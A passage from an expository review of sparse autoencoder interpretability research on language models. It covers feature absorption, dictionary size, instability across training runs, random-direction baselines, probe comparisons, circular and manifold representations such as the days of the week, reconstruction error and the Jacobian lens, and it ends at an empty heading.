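| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | a match with directions the experimenter chose |
| 4. Substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | the loss of GPT-4 when it runs on its SAE |
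| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour in the way the explanation implies | removing the latent for sadness from Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 6. Faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | a correct forecast of a new experiment |

A claim at a higher level can hold while one at a lower level fails. For instance, Gao and colleagues imagined an SAE with unlimited latents, which would pass the substitution test perfectly without identifying anything. Anyone who calls the latents the network's own features claims identification, and usually causal use too. The first studies of language models mostly tested substitution and causal use, because there were no known directions to check the latents against.

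### Absorption

An SAE can learn a feature incorrectly even under ideal conditions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this for features that form a hierarchy. For example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever "is the word *short*" is present.

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" are represented by perpendicular unit vectors *s* and *t*. The activation vector is then *s* + *t* on "short", *s* on other words that start with S, and zero on everything else. A faithful dictionary would use one latent for each feature. In an absorbing dictionary, the S latent still writes along *s* but reads along *s* − *t*, so it is inactive on "short". The other latent reads along *t* and writes along *s* + *t*, so it supplies the missing S direction.

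| Input | Probability | Strengths in the faithful dictionary (S, "short") | Strengths in the absorbing dictionary (S, "short") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| another word starting with S | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| anything else | 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. The sparsity penalty is λ times the average total strength, which is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 for the faithful dictionary and 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 for the absorbing one. Training therefore favours the dictionary whose S latent misses a word that starts with S. (The direction *s* + *t* has length √2, while SAEs usually keep writing directions at length one. Rescaling it raises the strength on "short" to 1.41 and the average to 0.34, which is still below 0.4.)

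Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily along a continuous path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one while reconstruction stays perfect, so training can reach the absorbing one by small adjustments. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries and doesn't show that absorption gives the lowest possible loss.

Superposition doesn't cause this absorption, since the two directions are perpendicular and there are enough dimensions for both. In an experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Slightly varying the strength of the general feature produced partial absorption. The general feature's latent dropped from 1 to about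 0.2 when the specific feature was also present, and sometimes to zero.

The researchers then looked for absorption in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model's task was to name a word's first letter. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the S latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount of the S direction.

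Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before setting the latent to zero. This is good evidence, at level 5, that the "short" latent had taken over part of the S latent's function.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Shi and colleagues say average rates reached about 35%. They also point out that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds, covers only first-letter spelling and has no estimate of false positives. Chanin's team think the measured rates are more likely too low than too high, because the measure counts only cases where a single latent does the absorbing.

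A latent may stay inactive on some text that fits its description, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as an alarm, for example for deceptive behaviour. People usually interpret a latent by looking at text where it is active. All of that text may fit the description, but they never see the cases the latent missed.

### Dictionary size changes the units

Wider dictionaries had more absorption. They also split latents into more specific ones, as Bricken and colleagues saw with base64. The sparsity penalty can produce such splits even if the network doesn't represent the finer distinctions.

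*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents needs two active latents to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square needs only one. All nine latents would be easy to interpret, but none would be one of the network's six features.

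*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov and colleagues, 2024) gives a still simpler case. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two things to find. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. In the language model GPT-2 Small, a single yes-or-no property about a name's position was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

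Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. Latents unlike anything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. Adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether.

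One way to test whether latents can be broken down is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. One such SAE, trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, had 2,304 latents, used about four for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The direction for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

These results show that making an SAE larger won't produce a final list of features. They are weaker evidence about whether the latents are the network's own features. GPT-2 could have its own Einstein feature, with a direction similar to those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. The second SAE was trained only on the first SAE's dictionary directions, so we can't use its results to distinguish such a feature from a latent that the first SAE formed by combining smaller features under the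 sparsity penalty.

Using a small dictionary doesn't solve the problem either, because an SAE with too few latents tends to merge features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. A more promising remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries that Shi and colleagues summarise, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. But the nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary in advance, so finding one there isn't evidence that the network has the same hierarchy.

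Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. That is sensible if the dictionary is used as a tool, but it means accepting that its size partly determines what counts as a unit.

### Different random starts

If the latents are the network's features, retraining an SAE from different random weights should give the same latents. Results have differed on how often it does. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in a second dictionary with 3,072 latents, while Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different latents.

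Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, and varied only the starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

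The researchers compared the effects of removing random groups of stable and unstable latents. They made the unstable groups four times as large because those latents were less active. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention word fragments, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and meanings.

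Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are not just noise, because they occupy a similar part of activation space in every run. They suggest that the SAE finds the same region each time but represents it with different directions. To test whether this could happen, they generated data with 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

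The explanation is plausible but fits GPT-2 rather loosely. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, which is less than the 80% for the stable ones but far more than the two dimensions of a plane. They also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

One of their controls gives more reason to trust the stable latents. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. Unlike many other measures, stability therefore detects something that GPT-2 learned. But a stable latent isn't necessarily one of the network's own features, because a consistent bias can also produce stable latents. For example, the sparsity penalty rewards absorption in every run. In the same experiments, 81% of latents were stable in SAEs with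 the original ReLU and sparsity penalty, far more than in TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance.

### Known directions that SAEs miss

The only direct test of identification uses data whose true directions the experimenter knows. The Conjecture report of 2022 had encouraging results on such data, but with only two features per dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each data point. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, using information that nobody has about a real network. They counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

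When all features were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK, which picks the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67% of the variance. Two other designs did about as badly, while the ordinary TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. A rare feature adds little to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to recover it.

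The test is hard because the compressed-sensing expression *k* log(*n*/*k*) comes to about 100 for these numbers, which is the number of dimensions in the data. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions can be found, so the other designs fail there because of their training or selection method. The test also confirms that a good reconstruction is very weak evidence that a model has identified the features. The features occurred independently, which real features don't, and Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be even harder.

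### Scores that random directions can reach

Researchers knew before SAEs that random directions can look meaningful. In a 2021 study that Shi and colleagues describe, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found a common pattern for 80% of BERT's neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. For one neuron, sentences from three collections of text led to three confident but contradictory descriptions.

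Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations may therefore be misleading.

Korznikov and colleagues extended the idea to entire dictionaries. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary with three restricted ones:

- In the frozen decoder, the writing directions stay at their random starting values.
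- In the soft-frozen decoder, each writing direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen encoder, the reading directions stay random.

All the other parts were trained. The table gives results with about 160 active latents per token. The probing score is the accuracy of predicting a concept from the single best latent, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without altering other facts about the city.

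| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. These results undermine the usual scores, especially probing, where even completely random writing directions did nearly as well as trained ones. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by luck.

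The editing result is less dramatic than it first appears, because the score that matched the trained dictionary came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are not really random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. With completely frozen writing directions, the editing score was clearly worse. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 still left a score of 0.68, so most of the editing ability doesn't require precise directions. At the other sites tested, in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, all the editing scores were close to 0.5, so those comparisons are weak evidence either way.

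Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues used a sentence-completion task in which GPT-2 Small must predict which of two people receives something. As a standard, they built supervised dictionaries with directions for the properties known to matter in the task. They then tested whether changing only a few latents could have the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a different prompt. Dictionaries with frozen random directions did much worse than trained SAEs, although the trained SAEs gave less control than the supervised dictionaries. One likely reason this result differs from that of the editing test is that only a few latents could be changed, and random directions can imitate almost any change only when many are combined.

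Some evaluations undervalue a correct dictionary. In an audit that Shi and colleagues summarise, Chanin (2026) tested a dictionary of 4,096 true directions with exactly correct strengths. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one common score.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. That seems right. Their controls show that several standard scores can't establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, but a trained SAE could still have found them even if its score is uninformative.

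### Comparisons with probes

Board games offer a compromise between artificial data and language. A transformer trained only on lists of moves learns to keep track of the board, and the true state of the board is known at every move. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on models of this kind for chess and Othello. They measured how well single latents detect properties such as "there is a knight on F3", and how much of the board one can rebuild from latents that are almost never wrong when active. For chess, the results were:

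| | Coverage of properties | Board rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models shows that the SAEs detected something the network had learned. But linear probes could read nearly every property, so the SAEs failed to isolate much of the accessible information. People chose the list of properties, which limits the comparison, because a network might use other units from which a probe can still compute the position of a knight.

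For language models, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes using the activations of Gemma-2-9B with probes using SAE latents on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. An SAE discards some information, so it would not be surprising if the latents did worse when training data were plentiful. Tests with few examples, wrong labels, rare categories or a change in the type of text are more informative. If the latents were the model's own concepts, a probe using them should have less to learn and be more robust. According to Shi and colleagues, the latents did worse on average in each of these conditions, though they did better on some individual datasets.

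Joshua Engels, who worked on that study, takes the results to suggest that SAEs are limited in capturing the "true ontology" of language models, meaning the set of concepts in which a model represents the world (*Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the tasks again use human categories, and a model with excellent concepts of its own might not have one for basketball players.

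Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts. Several simple methods detected the concepts better than SAEs, and prompting or further training steered the model better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

The steering comparison depends partly on which latent the researchers use. Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best predicted whether a concept was present, but that latent isn't necessarily the best one for steering. In an extreme example from a toy model, Bal found latents that had almost exactly the right direction for a feature, up to its sign, but were never active when that feature was present. This happened for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained dictionary and 17 of 22 in a degraded one. Some of these latents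 could still steer the output very precisely. One cause is the antipodal pairs of the 2022 toy model, where a single latent can match the directions of both features, up to sign, but be active for only one. Better latent selection may therefore improve steering, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, expect that such improvements could make SAEs more competitive.

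Peng and colleagues' main reply, however, is that in all these negative results the researcher names the concept first and then tries to detect it, steer with it or remove it. There are many good methods for that. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because it can list candidates. Movva and colleagues, for instance, used SAEs to find properties of news headlines that predict how many people click on them. Researchers at Anthropic used related methods to find out what a model represents while it plans a line of poetry or adds two numbers. In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues concede only that SAEs "may be" less effective for known concepts.

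This distinction fits the published results well and gives a good reason to keep using SAEs, but it doesn't establish that latents are the network's own features. A hypothesis about headlines can be useful even if the latent that suggested it was an accident of training, because someone can check the hypothesis against new headlines. But in a claim about how a language model plans a poem, the latent is supposed to be part of the explanation, and only interventions on the model can support the claim.

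### The estimator or the hypothesis

Most of these failures come from the SAEs used to estimate the features. Shi and colleagues stress that superposition is a claim about how a network arranges its feature directions, while absorption and splitting can occur in data without superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data to satisfy the superposition hypothesis, and most SAEs still missed the directions.

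But this defence also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis. If the method is too unreliable for a dictionary's failures to count as evidence, many of its successes shouldn't count either. Readable latents and good reconstructions once seemed to confirm that language models contain a long list of sparse features, but they are now weak evidence because dictionaries with heavily restricted directions can produce both. Some narrower findings are better evidence. Particular latents affect behaviour as their descriptions predict, about half of the latents in one GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, and trained dictionaries beat random ones when researchers could change only a few latents. These findings support the view that some latents correspond to something the network uses, but they don't show that those latents are the network's basic units, or that there are more such units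 than dimensions.

The assumption most in doubt is that each network has one definite list of features. In the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, such a list existed, but the SAEs could not recover it. In a real network, the same instability would also appear if there were no such list and many descriptions were equally good. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

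A method that reliably found known directions in realistic artificial data but found no reproducible ones in trained networks would be real evidence against the hypothesis. TopK comes closest so far. It recovered artificial features almost perfectly when they were equally common, but missed more than half once their frequencies became realistic. On Gemma's activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over its frozen versions on the usual scores. Because TopK misses so many realistic features and those scores are unreliable, the comparison can't show whether the hypothesis is wrong. Concepts that networks represent along curves, and activity that no dictionary has yet explained, challenge the hypothesis more directly.

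## What a feature is, when one direction is not enough

In a toy model, a feature is simply an entry in the experimenter's data. Real networks come with no such list, and Elhage and colleagues considered three ways to define a feature without one:

- any function of the input
- a property of the input that people can understand
- a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron

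Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat plus car" is as much a function of an image as "cat" is. Limiting features to properties that humans understand could exclude real ones, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might rely on but no chemist has described yet. Elhage and colleagues therefore wrote "Toy Models of Superposition" with a third definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

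A feature can be defined as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Later work on incidental polysemanticity counts against this definition, because a network with enough neurons for every feature may still represent several features with one neuron. The definition is also hard to apply, since checking one feature would mean training a much larger network, and nobody has said how large is sufficient.

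Elhage and colleagues were not very attached to the definition, as they thought it important not to commit to one too early. They cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class discusses a theorem about polyhedra and keeps revising what counts as a polyhedron as counterexamples turn up. Researchers have revised what counts as a "feature" in a similar way.

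### The weak and the strong hypothesis

None of the three definitions involves directions. The idea of directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, a name people use for both a weak claim, that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and a strong claim, that all of them do.

The weak claim has good support, including from a test that could easily have refuted it. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer on legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could not detect whether a square was black, white or empty, but a probe with a hidden layer could. When the researchers changed the activations until that probe's output matched a different board, the model played moves legal on the new board. The model seemed to use a nonlinear representation.

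Chris Olah suggested that the model might instead be using different features, and Neel Nanda found them. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to their paper, Nanda explains that the model plays both sides, so it represents each piece as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let *s* be 1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A piece is black when the product *st* is 1. The model has a direction for *s*, but *s* equals *st* only when Black is to move, about half the time, so a linear probe for colour fails.

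This was a success for the hypothesis, but it also shows how hard the strong claim is to refute. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one has in mind. If researchers can always look for a better list of features after a probe fails, no failed probe counts against the claim.

The strong claim could still be false. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1 into a single number:

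*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*)/*Z*

The brackets mean rounding down. With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.52, the result is *t* = 0.352. The first decimal place gives *x* rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining digits give *y*. No direction corresponds to *y*. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks often do this, because most of their computation is linear and they would have to unpack the two numbers before using them. The sudden jumps in the formula are also hard to learn and take many neurons to approximate.

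### The days of the week

The best-known evidence against the strong claim comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped the latents of GPT-2 dictionaries by the similarity of their directions and plotted what each group reconstructs. In one plot, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Other plots showed similar circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

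Engels and colleagues allow a feature to have several coordinates. To count as genuinely multi-dimensional, it must not split, under any rotation, into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently, and one for dogs might split into breeds, which never occur together. A feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, depend on each other, since if one is 1, the other must be 0. Real data rarely fit this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each group met it. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

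To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 right despite having the circle, while Mistral 7B got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the activation on the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. The plane of the circle therefore contains nearly all the information that later layers use about which day the prompt named.

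Engels concludes in his thesis that the circles refute the one-dimensional hypothesis. To see how strong this argument is, suppose that a dictionary has seven separate latents, one per day. Place Monday at an angle of 0° on a circle of radius 1, with the other days at steps of 51.4°. The direction of each day has a dot product of 0.62 with its neighbours, −0.22 with the days two steps away and −0.90 with those three steps away. Let the latent for each day have the strength

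*f* = ReLU(2.66 *d* · *h* − 1.66)

This is 1 on its own day and 0 on every other day. If each latent writes along its day's direction, the dictionary gives these results:

| Position on the circle | Monday latent | Tuesday latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | exact |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | exact |
| halfway between them | 0.74 | 0.74 | right angle, 33% too long |

So the seven latents reconstruct every day perfectly, with only one active at a time. They miss three things:

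- **The order of the days.** Nothing about the Tuesday latent by itself places it between Monday and Wednesday. The order appears only when someone compares the directions.
- **A general rule for adding days.** On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation by 103° from any starting day. With separate latents it takes seven rules, from Monday to Wednesday, from Tuesday to Thursday and so on.
- **Anything between two days.** The dictionary gets these positions wrong.

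It is not clear that the models use any of this. Engels and colleagues tried positions all over the plane and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But the answer would also depend on the angle if later layers only checked which of the seven directions had the highest reading, because that would divide the plane into seven sectors. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without calculating with that circle. The paper cites a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama adds in base 10 to reason about such concepts.

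### Circles from correlated words

Prieto and colleagues explain how a circle can form even if a network has no use for cyclic arithmetic. In their Wikipedia network, each month was a separate one-dimensional feature. Nearby months tend to occur in the same passages, which was enough to arrange the months in a circle. The same circle appeared when the researchers applied principal component analysis directly to the data.

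The mathematics is simple if the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The principal components of such data are waves around the calendar. One component is constant, and the slowest waves come as a pair, so month number *i* has the coordinates

cos(2π*i*/12) and sin(2π*i*/12)

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. If correlation falls steadily with distance, this slower pair of waves accounts for more of the variance than the faster waves, so a network with too few dimensions keeps this pair first. The constant component may also have a counterpart in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues usually found the circle there in the second and third components, while the first represented overall intensity.

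Prieto and colleagues confirmed the role of width using artificial data with 12 features correlated in this way. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, which saved space. With six to ten, it used antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

This account is compatible with the patching experiments, because it concerns how the circle forms, while they test whether later layers use it. But if Prieto and colleagues are right about language models too, a circle is weak evidence that the network represents the days as one two-dimensional feature. The days could be seven one-dimensional features with unusually large overlaps. That would be consistent with the strong hypothesis, but not with the older assumption that feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

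### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, as if the circle of days represented continuous time. Seven separate features, one for each day of the week, would not explain this result.

Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found such shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then steered the day halfway to its neighbour along the ring in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted time changed by about a minute at most. Steering by the same distance in a direction outside the plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the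 model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved closer to the centre as the uncertainty grew. They were 21–27% closer when the prompt was evenly split. This suggests that the space between two days doesn't represent uncertainty about which one is meant. The result is roughly what the one-dimensional hypothesis predicts, where each day has its own direction and the distance along it gives the strength.

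The gaps between the days also remained in natural text. The same day's activation varied widely across web excerpts, but when the researchers swapped the other six days into each excerpt, they found that the surrounding text mostly shifted all seven together. After they removed this common shift, the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. An earlier study found that steering around the circle changed the output smoothly, but it intervened close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered in an early layer, the output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly in between. Part of this pattern arises because the days are separate words in the model's vocabulary. The evidence favours the seven latents more than one might expect, given how well known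 the circle is. But days are discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or lengths.

### Curves covered by many latents

A count of characters is a better test because it takes many closely spaced values. In 2025, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text wrapped to a fixed width. To decide whether the next word fits, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. They found that the model represents this count along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. A straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count would use far too many dimensions.

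The dictionary covered the curve with a series of latents, each active over a limited range of counts. Each is easy to describe, but none alone represents the character count. This resembles splitting, except that the latents cover one continuous quantity.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, work out what it would mean for a dictionary to capture such a shape, or manifold. Their model of an activation vector is a sum of points, each from a different low-dimensional manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. They distinguish three outcomes:

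- In **capture**, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and their strengths vary together as the value changes.
- In **tiling**, each latent covers only its own stretch, as with the character counts.
- In **dilution**, many redundant latents are active at once, some specific and some not, so the shape is hard to see in any of them.

They prove that capture is possible if the reconstruction error is low and the dictionary's directions overlap little enough. For a manifold in a *k*-dimensional space, the limit on the overlap is 1/(2*k* − 1), or 1/3 for a circle in a plane. The directions for neighbouring days in the example above overlap by 0.62, so the proof does not cover a dictionary with one latent per day.

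The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial data that combined known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer, they broke the manifolds into unrelated pieces, and with many more, they diluted them. Even then, the researchers could recover the manifolds by grouping latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other. They argue that grouping latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, is not always enough.

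Their theory gives a good account of some SAE failures. Many different tilings can cover the same curve equally well, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation for unstable latents. Changing a single latent can push the activation off the curve, which may be why steering is often unreliable. But Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks are sums of manifolds. And as the weekdays show, a smooth curve can pass through a set of points even when the space between them represents nothing in the network.

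### What the dictionaries leave out

An SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and researchers call this part its dark matter. Engels found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict a significant fraction of it. SAEs of different sizes also tended to have difficulty reconstructing the same tokens, so the error is not just random noise.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the SAE's error into three parts: features the SAE has not learned, dense features (those active on most inputs), and errors the SAE introduces. The paper suggests that the predictable part of the error consists mostly of unlearned and dense features, and the rest mostly of introduced errors. A larger dictionary could pick up more of the unlearned features. Dense features are a more basic problem because the method assumes that features are sparse.

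Engels also trained the surrounding parts of the model further while keeping the SAE fixed, which removed 30–55% of the loss that the SAE's reconstruction adds. This makes SAEs more useful in practice, but the SAE then describes an altered model.

Explanations built from latents also have gaps. When Anthropic's researchers applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. The figure is their own estimate rather than a measured success rate, but they had reason to want the method to work, so they probably didn't understate its success.

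Explained variance can also be a poor guide to what matters. In 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. The researchers find these directions by calculating how a small change in the activation vector would alter the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts, then apply the model's own conversion from final activations to token scores. The reading along a token's direction estimates how much the activation disposes the model to produce that token, now or later.

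The researchers took vectors that represent concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approximated each with at most 16 lens directions. This component typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another sport. They repeated this for other categories, and rescaled all the changes to the same size:

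| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| lens directions alone | 88% of trials |
| lens component of the concept vector | 59% |
| the rest of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also kept the relevant lens readings at their original values, the effect of the remainder dropped to zero.

An SAE trained to reconstruct these concept vectors would reduce its error far more by capturing the remaining 93% than by capturing the small part that determines the answer. However, the test measures the model's output, and the researchers chose the lens directions for their influence on that output. The remainder may matter for other things. In one experiment, the model continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the top lens readings, so it must have represented the tense in another way.

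*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that a direction's influence on later layers can be completely unrelated to how much the activations vary along it. In its example, changes along one direction always affect later layers in the same way. Changes along a second direction have equally large effects, but these reverse from one context to the next and average out to zero. The lens finds only the first direction. If the activations have variance β along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first direction's share of the variance is β/(1 + β), which can be arbitrarily small. With β = 0.07, it is 6.5%. An invited commentary, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, likewise warns against equating the space of lens directions with the space the model uses for reasoning.

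### Decomposing the weights instead

Dictionaries decompose activations, which depend on the data as well as the network. Another approach decomposes the weights, because they determine what the network computes. Shi and colleagues count weight decomposition as one of four families of methods for recovering features, alongside probes, sparse dictionaries and methods such as transcoders.

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original. The method aims to make each component as simple as possible and to have as few as possible necessary for any one input. In the 2022 toy model, the obvious components are copies of the table *W* with all columns but one set to zero. Each component is necessary only when its feature is present, and the method recovered the features in this case.

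This approach treats mechanisms as the basic unit and defines a feature as whatever a mechanism responds to. A mechanism that adds days of the week could act on the whole circle of days, so researchers wouldn't have to decide beforehand whether the days are one feature or seven. The components must add up to the original weights, so they leave no unexplained remainder like an SAE's, but the division into components can still be wrong.

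The early demonstrations used toy networks, and the 50-neuron network from the compressed-computation dispute is a poor test of whether the method finds the right mechanisms. This evidence is too limited to show that the method can replace dictionaries, though the method does avoid some of their assumptions.

### The definition that fits best

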